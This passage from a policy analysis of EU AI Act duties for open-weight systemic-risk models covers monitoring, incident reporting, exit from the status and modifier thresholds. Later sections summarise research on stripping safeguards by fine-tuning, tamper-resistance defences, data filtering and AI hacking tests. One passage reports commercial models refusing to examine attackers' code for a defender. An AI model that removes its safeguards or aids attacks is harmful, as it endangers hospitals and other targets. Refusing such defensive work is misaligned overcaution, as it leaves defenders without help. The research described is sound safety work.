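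A provider that runs an open-weight model on its own service must also monitor the model there. This helps, but the people using the service may not be representative of everyone who uses the model. Someone planning a crime has a good reason to download the weights instead, to avoid being monitored.

Under the Code's glossary, this monitoring must continue "until the retirement of the model from being made available on the market", but the wording does not specify who has to stop making the model available. The duty could therefore end when the provider stops offering the model, or only when everyone has stopped supplying it.

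If Meta removed Llama 3.1 405B from its own pages in 2028 but a cloud company in Frankfurt kept renting out access to it until 2031, Meta's monitoring would end in 2028 on the narrow reading and in 2031 on the broad one.

Common sense favors the narrow reading. People usually speak of a developer retiring its own model, and the developer knows when it did so. On the broad reading, the developer might never be sure that its duty had ended, because it cannot check every host in Europe to find out whether someone still supplies the model.

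The broad reading fits the legal texts better. Where the AI Act defines a term, the Code uses that definition, and Article 3(10) defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", without limiting this to supply by the provider. The narrow reading would also let a provider end its monitoring by deleting a web page, even if the model was as widely used as before. That is hard to reconcile with the Code's instruction to interpret every measure in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

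Even on the broad reading, the duty to monitor could end while people are still using the model. Friends who pass copies to each other are not engaged in a commercial activity, so their sharing would not keep the duty in force.

Retirement would not end the provider's other duties either. Signatories must report serious incidents throughout the model's lifecycle, which the European Commission takes to include its use as well as its time on the market. If Meta retired the model in 2028 and learned in 2030 that someone had used an old copy to cause a disaster, it would still have to report the disaster, as long as the model still had systemic-risk status.

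The dispute may matter less in practice because the Code requires only "appropriate" monitoring and calls for scrutiny proportionate to the risk at each point in the model's lifecycle. A provider that no longer offers a model could reasonably reduce its monitoring to an occasional search for dangerous modified versions.

### Incident reports, updates and records

Deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the type of harm. Under the Code, a signatory has 2 days if its model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 10 days for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Signatories must also report if they suspect with reasonable likelihood that their model caused such harm.

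These periods begin when the provider learns of its model's involvement, not when the harm occurs. If criminals used a downloaded copy of Llama 3.1 405B to help shut down a regional power grid in March, and the police revealed the model's role in October, Meta's two days would start in October. If the criminals had instead used a service that Meta ran, Meta might have found their requests in its logs months earlier.

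The Code partly compensates by requiring signatories to look for incidents. They must review police and media reports, research papers, social media and incident databases, and tell users and modifiers how to report problems. A provider of an open-weight model can do all of this, though it will still miss incidents in which nobody identifies the model.

The provider will also struggle to complete the reports, because a full report includes an analysis of the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs that produced them, and both may exist only on the attacker's computer. The Code allows for this by asking for information "to the best of their knowledge" and letting signatories record what they do not yet have.

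Until an incident is resolved, the signatory must submit a further report at least every four weeks. The Code treats an incident as resolved once the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. For a closed model, this could mean blocking the method the attacker used. For an open-weight model, the attacker could keep using the old version after a corrected one was published, so the AI Office would have to decide whether publishing the correction was enough. If it decided otherwise, the reports might have to continue indefinitely.

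Besides incident reports, signatories must give the AI Office a general report on each model and update it if they have reason to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Grounds for an update can include new tools, more computing power when the model runs, new ways of building the model into products, and better testing methods. Any of these can affect a released model even if its provider does nothing.

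The first version of the report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's reasoning would fail. This description could be especially useful for open-weight models. A provider might write that its reasoning holds only while no public modification of the model scores above 50% on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises. If someone then published a version that scored 60%, the provider would have to reassess the model and update its report within a reasonable time. The provider could not change that version, but the AI Office would learn of the danger.

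Release hardly affects record-keeping. Signatories must keep information about serious incidents for at least five years, and technical documentation for at least ten years after the model reached the market, so until at least July 2034 for a model released in July 2024. The duty to make named people responsible for managing risk also continues after release, because it concerns the provider's own organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four such responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company can assign all four whether or not it has published the weights.

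### When a provider can stop guarding the weights

The Code's security commitment ends when the weights are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted", since there is no point in guarding weights that anyone can copy. Until then, signatories must at least prepare for an attack by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on it.

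Article 55 itself sets no end date for cybersecurity protection, but under Recital 115 protection should last throughout the lifecycle only "if appropriate", so a provider that had not signed the Code could make the same argument. A provider that publishes one version of a model and keeps a stronger one private should continue to protect the private version.

Releasing a model can also end other companies' security duties. The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. If a company keeps its model private and a rival publishes a stronger one, the company no longer has to protect its own weights under this commitment, because a thief could get a more capable model by downloading the rival's.

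On that reasoning, it should not matter whether the rival's model has systemic-risk status. If that model later lost the status, its weights would still be online and the thief would still prefer them. The Code's wording is less clear. The exemption refers simply to a "model", which the glossary defines as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk unless the word "AI" comes before it. On a literal reading, the Paris company could have to start guarding its weights again when the rival's model lost its status, even though the risk of theft had not changed. The purpose of the exemption strongly favours ignoring the released model's status.

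### Lighter duties before exit

The Code already reduces some duties for models that others have overtaken. Signatories must send the AI Office updated reports at least every six months, but only for the most capable models they have on the market. Once Meta offers several better models, an old one no longer needs these regular updates, though Meta must still update the report when something important changes.

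A larger reduction applies to a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, a model must score no higher than a reference model on suitable tests, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way the model could cause harm, and know of no difference in safeguards that would materially increase the risk. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the six-monthly updates end, and the signatory need not arrange independent evaluations, give outside evaluators free access or publish a summary of its report.

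A provider will find it hard to qualify an open-weight model by comparing it with a closed one. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scores far below today's leading closed models, but users can remove its safeguards, which could increase the risk. Its provider would do better to choose another open-weight model as the reference. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full assessment, and the signatory must know enough about it to make the comparison.

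For an overtaken model that meets these conditions, losing the status changes less than the full list of duties suggests. It would mainly free the provider from monitoring, incident reports, occasional new tests and record-keeping. Supporters of removing the status from old models can argue that this would sacrifice little supervision, while opponents can reply that the remaining duties are light enough to keep.

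### What the provider gains from exit

When the European Commission accepts a rebuttal, the extra duties end as soon as it informs the provider. The Commission's Guidelines describe no transition period. Read literally, they would let a provider in the middle of investigating a serious incident stop sending the four-weekly reports, and the Code's rules on keeping records would also lapse. The Commission could avoid this by having the provider agree beforehand to finish open investigations and preserve its files. Providers can also continue to follow the Code voluntarily after the duties end.

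A company with other systemic-risk models would save less, because it would have to keep the teams and procedures that serve them. A company whose only such model lost the status could drop those teams and procedures. It might also avoid extra questions from the AI Office like those Mätzler describes.

When a model loses its systemic-risk status, its provider still has the basic duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also have a representative there. The authorities can still ask for information, and the provider must cooperate.

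Once a model loses its systemic-risk status, a provider with a qualifying open-source licence is exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing an EU representative. The provider must still have a copyright policy and summarise the training data, because publishing a model's weights may reveal little about its data.

To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it freely. The provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use, and it must not charge for any of this indirectly. For example, a model does not qualify if users can get it only from a website with paid advertisements, or if commercial users have to pay while academics do not. The provider may sell optional support.

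Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 405B almost certainly fails this test. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users when Meta released the model must request a separate licence from Meta. This condition affects very few companies, but paragraph 83 of the Guidelines rules out this kind of user threshold. The licence's bans on dangerous uses are less of a problem, because the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions that protect public safety or fundamental rights.

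If Llama 3.1 405B lost its systemic-risk status, Meta would therefore still have to maintain the documentation and keep an EU representative. It could probably qualify for the exemptions by reissuing the model under a standard free licence such as Apache 2.0, if it met the other conditions.

After a model with a free licence loses its systemic-risk status, the AI Office would lose the safety reports on it and could also lose the routine technical documentation and its contact in the EU. It would keep the documentation and the contact for a model with a more restrictive licence. Yet the Commission is more likely to need such information about a model that anyone can alter, especially if it later considers designating that model again. Public weights make up for part of the loss, since the AI Office can download and test the model itself.

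Companies that build products on the model are entitled to information about it from the provider while it has systemic-risk status. Once the status ends, a free licence removes that entitlement, and they must rely on what the provider has published. They can also report suspected infringements to the AI Office through a channel that the European Commission opened when enforcement began, but the provider would have fewer duties after the status ends.

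### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's one-third rule, the line above which someone who modifies Llama 3.1 405B normally becomes the provider of the new version is

(3.8 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

At approximately six operations per weight per token, a modifier would have to train the model on about 5.2 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, a third of the 15.6 trillion that Meta used. The invented examples below show how far most fine-tuning would be from that threshold.

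| Modification of Llama 3.1 405B | Training tokens | Compute in FLOP | How far below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals with 1,000 examples of 500 tokens, used three times | 1.5 million | 3.6 × 10^18 | About 3.5 million times |
| Teaching it to answer customers with 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens | 100 million | 2.4 × 10^20 | About 52,000 times |
| Improving its command of a neglected language with a very large collection of text | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 | About 52 times |

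The one-third rule measures how much compute a modification uses, which can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Training on 100 billion tokens of Estonian literature would take tens of thousands of times as much compute as removing the model's refusals, but would probably do less to help a criminal. Because the rule is only an indication, the Commission could still treat someone who made a small but very dangerous change as a provider, but modifiers can hardly predict when it would.

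The Commission defends a relative threshold by arguing that the same modification takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. A fixed threshold would cover people who modified large models but not those who made the same modification to small ones.

If modifiers cannot be expected to know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the Guidelines substitute a fixed figure. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for an original with systemic-risk status, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models. Neither figure applies to Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta has published the model's training compute.

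The fixed thresholds for cases where the original model's training compute is unknown could well apply to other open-weight models. Anyone who downloads a model can count its weights, but the provider may not have revealed how many tokens it used in training. If such a model lost its systemic-risk status, the threshold above which a modifier becomes a provider would fall a hundredfold, although the model itself had not changed. For example, nobody outside the company might be able to estimate the training compute of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B. The language project in the table would use 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP to modify it, which is below the threshold while the original has the status and about seven times the threshold afterwards. The project's organisers would then become providers, though normally with only the basic duties.

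Losing systemic-risk status also changes what counts as the original model's training compute. The total can include compute used to produce synthetic training data if the model has the status, but for other models the Commission counts only the compute that directly changed the weights. A modifier close to the one-third threshold might therefore have to recalculate that threshold.

Anyone who crosses the line by modifying a model with systemic-risk status must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties, because the Commission presumes that the new version also has high-impact capabilities. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, later modifiers would have these duties even if the original model had lost its status. The Guidelines count the compute behind existing weights when someone uses them as the starting point for a new model. Someone who added 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to Meta's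 3.8 × 10^25 would have a model with a total of 5.1 × 10^25, which is well above the systemic-risk threshold.

The end of systemic-risk status matters more to those who modify smaller models that the Commission designated individually. Suppose a designated model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a company modifies it using another 2.5 × 10^24, more than a third of the original compute. The total, 8.5 × 10^24, is still below the general threshold of 10^25. The new version would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities while the original had the status, but not after the original lost it.

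### Who answers for smaller changes

Most modifiers will remain far below the threshold. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that the original provider implicitly remains responsible for compliance in these cases. The Guidelines do not state this outright, but the Commission's reasoning supports it. The Commission holds modifiers responsible for large modifications because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how they will change the systemic risk, which implies that the provider can foresee the effects of many smaller ones.

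While Llama 3.1 405B has systemic-risk status, Meta would therefore have to consider in its risk assessment that people will fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. The Code supports this reading, since it requires safeguards that withstand fine-tuning and encourages cooperation with those who modify the model. Meta should test the kinds of alteration it can foresee and respond if it learns of a dangerous one, but it does not have to find and test every altered copy. The Guidelines concern only the AI Act, so they do not settle who must compensate a victim.

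Systemic-risk duties for these smaller changes are among the few things that exit would remove completely, because Meta's duties would have ended and the modifier would never have had any. A company that put the altered model into a product could still have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, depending on what the product does. A person who posted an unrestricted version for others to download might have no duties under the Act.

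Orrick notes a possible exception, based on the Blue Guide (the Commission's general guidance on EU product law), for someone who markets a modified model under their own name or trademark. If it applies, a company that sold a lightly altered Llama model under its own brand would become a provider even if it used far less than a third of the original compute. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 62 of the Guidelines, under which a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the model changes significantly. The Commission should settle this, because publishing an altered model under a new name takes almost no effort.

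### What users can learn from the public list

A provider may be unable to contact people who have already downloaded its model. The public list that the European Commission must keep under Article 52(6) could be one of the few ways for them to find out that the model's status has changed.

Users could learn less from the list than they might expect. If a model is missing, the Commission may have accepted a rebuttal, the provider may not have notified the Commission, or the model may never have come near the threshold. The Act does not require the list to give reasons or removal dates. A user could easily take removal to mean that the Commission had found the model safe, when it might only have found that newer models were more capable.

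An entry would also describe the model in general, not the particular copy someone is running. A hospital might find Llama 3.1 405B on the list, read Meta's published safety summary, and not realise that its supplier had installed a version with the safeguards removed. The Commission has been cautious about such details even for hosted models. In September 2026 it would not comment on which versions of models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen, who cites the German technology site Heise.

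Signatories' published summaries should be more useful to users than the list, since they describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. But signatories need to publish them only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they need not correct them after a model loses the status. An old summary could stay online for years while people found new ways to misuse the model. The Commission could reduce confusion by keeping former systemic-risk models in a separate part of the list, stating when and why each lost the status and warning that the assessment covered only the original version.

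## Whether a released model becomes more or less dangerous with time

A released model can become more or less dangerous over time, even though the weights in a downloaded file never change. The danger can grow as people learn to get more out of the model, and shrink as newer models overtake it and defenders fix some of the weaknesses it could help an attacker exploit. Supporters of letting released models lose their systemic-risk status stress that old models fall behind, while opponents stress that nobody can stop people from improving the copies. Both are partly right, and which effect is larger depends on the kind of harm.

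### Capability, rank and defence

A model's absolute capability is what a skilled user can get it to do with the tools and fine-tuning available at the time. Its rank is how that capability compares with that of newer models. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities depends on rank. But whether a cyberattack on a hospital succeeds depends on what the attacker's model can do and how well the hospital has protected its network.

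A model can fall in rank while becoming more useful to an attacker. In May 2026, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score was 140.8 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It was 150.0 for GPT-5, a closed model OpenAI released the same week, and 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026. Suppose that better tools and fine-tuning had added a hypothetical five points to what people could get out of gpt-oss-120b over those eight months. It would then have reached 145.8, but it would have trailed GPT-5.5 Pro by 13.6 points, compared with the 9.2 points by which it first trailed GPT-5.

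| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, as a skilled user could run it | 140.8 | 145.8 |
| OpenAI's closed model | 150.0 | 159.4 |
| Gap | 9.2 | 13.6 |

People could do more with gpt-oss-120b in April 2026 than on its release in August 2025, although it had fallen further behind the leading models. If breaking into a typical hospital's network took a score of 144, the model would not have been good enough on release but would have been by April 2026, when it scored 145.8, unless hospitals had improved their defences enough to push the required score above that.

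No single score determines whether a real attack succeeds, and the scores are rough. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for gpt-oss-120b is 135 to 148, which is wider than the improvement in the hypothetical example. But a regulator who looked only at the gap would think the model had become safer, even though the danger to the hospital had increased.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* is the most detailed public test of how much capability an attacker could add to a released model. The researchers tested the company's own gpt-oss-120b, assuming an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. Such an attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train this one much further. The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in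 which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser while working through specialist questions. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

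The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It answered written questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

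Biology scores rose substantially during training, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The training made little difference to hacking. The model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but by less than the margin of error. On five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

In most of the failed hacking attempts, the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools, ignored hints or gave up on promising approaches too soon. These failures had little to do with security knowledge. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching a copy of some software at home could fail that many times without being detected, but one trying to break into a live system would probably set off alarms.

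According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions had not reached the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking. The company published the weights.

The study is good evidence about what a well-funded attacker could have done in August 2025, but much weaker evidence about later years. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they might have achieved more by restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had removed from the model's training data. The hacking result may become outdated especially quickly, because other people can write software that tracks time, takes notes and divides a long task into short ones, which would help with the failures the researchers saw.

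### More computation and better tools

An attacker can also improve a model's results without training it, by letting it work longer. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a study of AI hacking, measures models by how long their tasks would take a human expert. According to a summary of the study, OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks of about 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failed tasks with a budget of ten million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours.

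The weights were the same in both tests. The provider of a downloaded model cannot limit how much computation each user applies, as a company running a closed model can. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, notes that improvements of this kind are much easier to scale for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

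Extra computation does not always help. OpenAI had several copies of gpt-oss-120b answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer, but the scores did not improve. On hacking tasks, letting the model choose the best of several next steps added at most four percentage points. More attempts do little if the model keeps making the same mistake. They help most when a task has a clear test of success, such as whether a program has crashed, because the attacker can discard the failures.

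Llama 3.1 405B would probably gain less from longer runs than a newer model, because Meta did not train it to reason in this way. The threefold improvement of GPT-5.3 Codex is therefore a poor guide to how much more people can now do with Llama 3.1 405B. Someone could try to teach Llama this kind of reasoning by fine-tuning it on a reasoning model's answers.

### How well safeguards survive

Fine-tuning can also make a model less restrained without making it more capable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, trying up to 40 settings for each pairing of model and method. They scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. To exclude models that had become incoherent, they counted only versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of general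 knowledge and reasoning.

Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering, including five trained to resist it. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Most of the models had at most eight billion weights, but smaller experiments on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

The scores measure how readily a model complies and how good its answers look to an automated judge, but not whether the answers would work. A weak model with no safeguards may give a confident but useless answer, so losing safeguards matters more in a capable model. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between what a model will do with and without its safeguards grows with model size.

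People usually remove a model's safeguards soon after its release. Within months of the release of gpt-oss, Özcan and colleagues reported that hundreds of unrestricted versions had appeared. The danger from lost safeguards therefore rises early and then mostly levels off. This danger is a reason to test a model without its safeguards before publishing it, but it doesn't imply that the model will be more dangerous in its fifth year than in its second.

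### Training that resists tampering

Some developers try to make safeguards harder to remove by simulating attacks during training or by changing how the model processes harmful requests. They have often reported that these defences hold for thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues note that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps.

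Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three models and attacked the 21 defended models. None withstood the full set of attacks while remaining useful. Two defences cut the Llama models' scores on the general test from about 40% to below 10%, roughly the level of guessing, yet the models still gave harmful answers after tampering. The most promising defence lowered one model's average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

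Results were better against a deliberately weakened attack. One defence that the researchers tuned to this attack reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Such defences may therefore stop people who make little effort. But they are no reason for the Commission to assume that a model's safeguards are still in place years after release, particularly since one skilled person can publish an altered version for everyone else.

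### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the training data has a better record. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first removed documents that might provide knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. A more selective version used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

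The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of scientific text. The models still showed substantial resistance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the filtering method as more than ten times as resistant as safeguards added after training.

This was a long attack by the standards of such experiments, but a small one compared with the original training:

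(550 × 10^9) ÷ (305 × 10^6) ≈ 1,800.

The attackers used one token for every 1,800 in the original training, and each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. An attacker with the budget OpenAI imagined, a million dollars or more, could do much more training. The models were also small. At six operations per weight per token, each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of the compute threshold in Article 51. The experiment does not show how long filtering would withstand attacks in a model large enough to have systemic-risk status.

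Filtering also failed when the researchers included a passage containing the answer with their question, because the filtered models could use it. A separate defence that disrupts the model's handling of dangerous topics helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model may contribute little if the information is easy to find, because a person could look it up without the model. Material that is easy to find but hard to understand is a greater concern, since a model can explain it.

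Filtering training data can be too weak to matter, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI cut the text from several biology datasets by about half. To test the effect, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. The two did about equally well in biology. This compares only two models, which may differ in other ways, but it suggests that a model can learn the subject from half of the material.

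Newer studies have extended the work without settling how it applies to the largest models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a way to remove short passages rather than whole documents. It tests the method on medical knowledge because training models large enough to have dangerous capabilities was too expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures the computing needed to recover what protein models of several sizes lost under different amounts of filtering. It also describes a related technique, in which the developer concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small group of weights and deletes them before release, but can keep a complete version for trusted users.

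Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. A general assistant can do without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but programmers need to know how attacks work to prevent them. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

### The gap between open and closed models in 2026

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding the earliest closed model that performed as well as the latest open one. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average gap of three months in general ability. By May 2026 it had found a gap of four months for the period since January, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than before. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the blogger yaroslavvb used a different index and found a gap of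 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI.

Open models are further behind in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first public measurement of this gap in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

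| Source | Date | Ability | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General | 3.4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The figures do not show a clear trend, because they come from different tests and each depends on when a few companies happened to release their models. A single number also does not show which abilities open models have caught up on, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*.

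An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. In yaroslavvb's comparison, GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model when GLM-5.2 came out scored 60. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released and still significantly less capable at it than the strongest closed American models. CAISI's figures for Chinese and American models since early 2025, reported by The Decoder, show both groups improving steadily and the Chinese models staying behind.

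These measurements cover only the newest open-weight models, so they do not show how far behind an older one such as Llama 3.1 405B is, or how long an attacker would take to switch to something better. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of decisions to release weights, distinguishes between the gap between release dates, the time an attacker needs to find a substitute, and the attacks or defences that people actually deploy. A four-month gap could delay a gang for much longer if it has to rebuild its tools, or not at all if it can already use the closed model.

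### Whether people go on using old models

An old model can do little harm if everyone has abandoned it, but the evidence that this happens is thin. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. New models therefore spread quickly. The other five were older, less advanced or more specialised, so the list does not suggest that users abandon all other models when a new one appears.

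Download counts, such as the three million a month for gpt-oss-120b, are a poor guide to how many people use a model. A company's servers may automatically download the same model thousands of times, and a person who has saved a copy can use it every day without being counted again.

Some users have reasons to stay with an old model. AISI notes that open-weight models give them a dependable base that the provider cannot change or withdraw. A company that has spent months testing a product may not want to repeat the work every time a better model comes out. Researchers also keep using old models to compare their results with earlier ones. When Hossain and colleagues tested defences in 2026, two of their three models were versions of Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024.

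Criminals probably have less reason to keep using an older model. They can switch without anyone's approval, and newer models offer better results on cheaper equipment. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Someone who struggled to run Llama 3.1 405B could therefore soon get similar results from a much smaller model. But a criminal with a working method may see no need to change it, and nobody has good data on what criminals run on their own machines.

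### What a model several months behind can do

AISI's tests give the best public indication of how dangerous such a model can be. The institute used 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, from those suitable for people with little security knowledge to those that normally require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at every level as the best closed models from February. Its safeguards largely failed to impede the tests.

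AISI also tested whether models could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. A full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46, compared with $85 for either closed model.

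On this evidence, GLM-5.2 could help an attacker with many parts of an operation but could not complete a long one alone. The test may have made attacks look easier than they are, because no staff were watching the network for intruders and no alarms went off. It may also have understated GLM-5.2's abilities, since AISI did not fine-tune the model or adapt its tools to the model. AISI could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skills or because it could not keep a long plan going. If planning was the problem, better tools might later solve it without any change to the weights.

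Closed models had already gone further and completed the whole 32-step attack. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an updated version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The two models were close on AISI's expert-level tasks, where Mythos Preview scored 68.6% in an earlier test and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI warned that the gap it had measured did not predict whether open models would make the same jump.

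By October, there was direct evidence that an open-weight model trailing by six or seven months could help with serious attacks. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for about $1,000 each. Because the researchers directed the model to known flaws, the result does not show that it could have found them alone. But most Firefox users would have been exposed until the update arrived.

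The next models to be overtaken may be far more dangerous than the last ones. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. A model at that level can attack many well-protected systems without human help. If open-weight models keep trailing by six or seven months, one could reach the same level in 2027.

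This weakens the case for letting every model leave systemic-risk status once it falls a fixed distance behind the best models. Such a rule would treat two models that were equally far behind in the same way, even if one was more dangerous. Llama 3.1 405B, which solves 8% of the Cybench exercises without further fine-tuning, may be fairly harmless as a hacking tool whatever its rank. But an open-weight model that could break into well-protected networks would still be dangerous after a better one appeared, unless those networks had become more secure.

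### Which weaknesses defenders can repair in time

Software is the area where an old model is most likely to become less dangerous in absolute terms. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an old open-weight model can find 20 of them. The developers use a stronger closed model to find 60 flaws, including 18 of those 20, and repair all 60. An attacker using the old model can then find only two, even though the model is as good at finding flaws as before.

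The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. AISI calls it a preparation window, in which organisations with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026 to speed up this work. The clearinghouse collects flaws found with the help of AI, checks them, and passes the most urgent to government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

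Repairs protect users only once they are installed, and that can take time. The Firefox experiment worked because attackers could read the fix before most people had installed it. Firefox is one of the easier cases, since it can update itself within days. A hospital may run equipment that the manufacturer no longer updates or that the hospital cannot switch off for maintenance. In the example, a hospital that never installed the repairs would still have all 20 flaws that the old model could find. New versions of a program can also introduce new flaws.

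Open-weight models can help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked commercial models to examine the attackers' code, but the models refused. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes Papadatos, who calls this overstated because hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

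One incident cannot settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term. Tse and colleagues argue that the net effect of open release depends on whether defences spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers. The answer will probably vary even within one country. A bank with a large security team may be safer from GLM-5.3 in 2028 than it is today, while a small clinic may not be.

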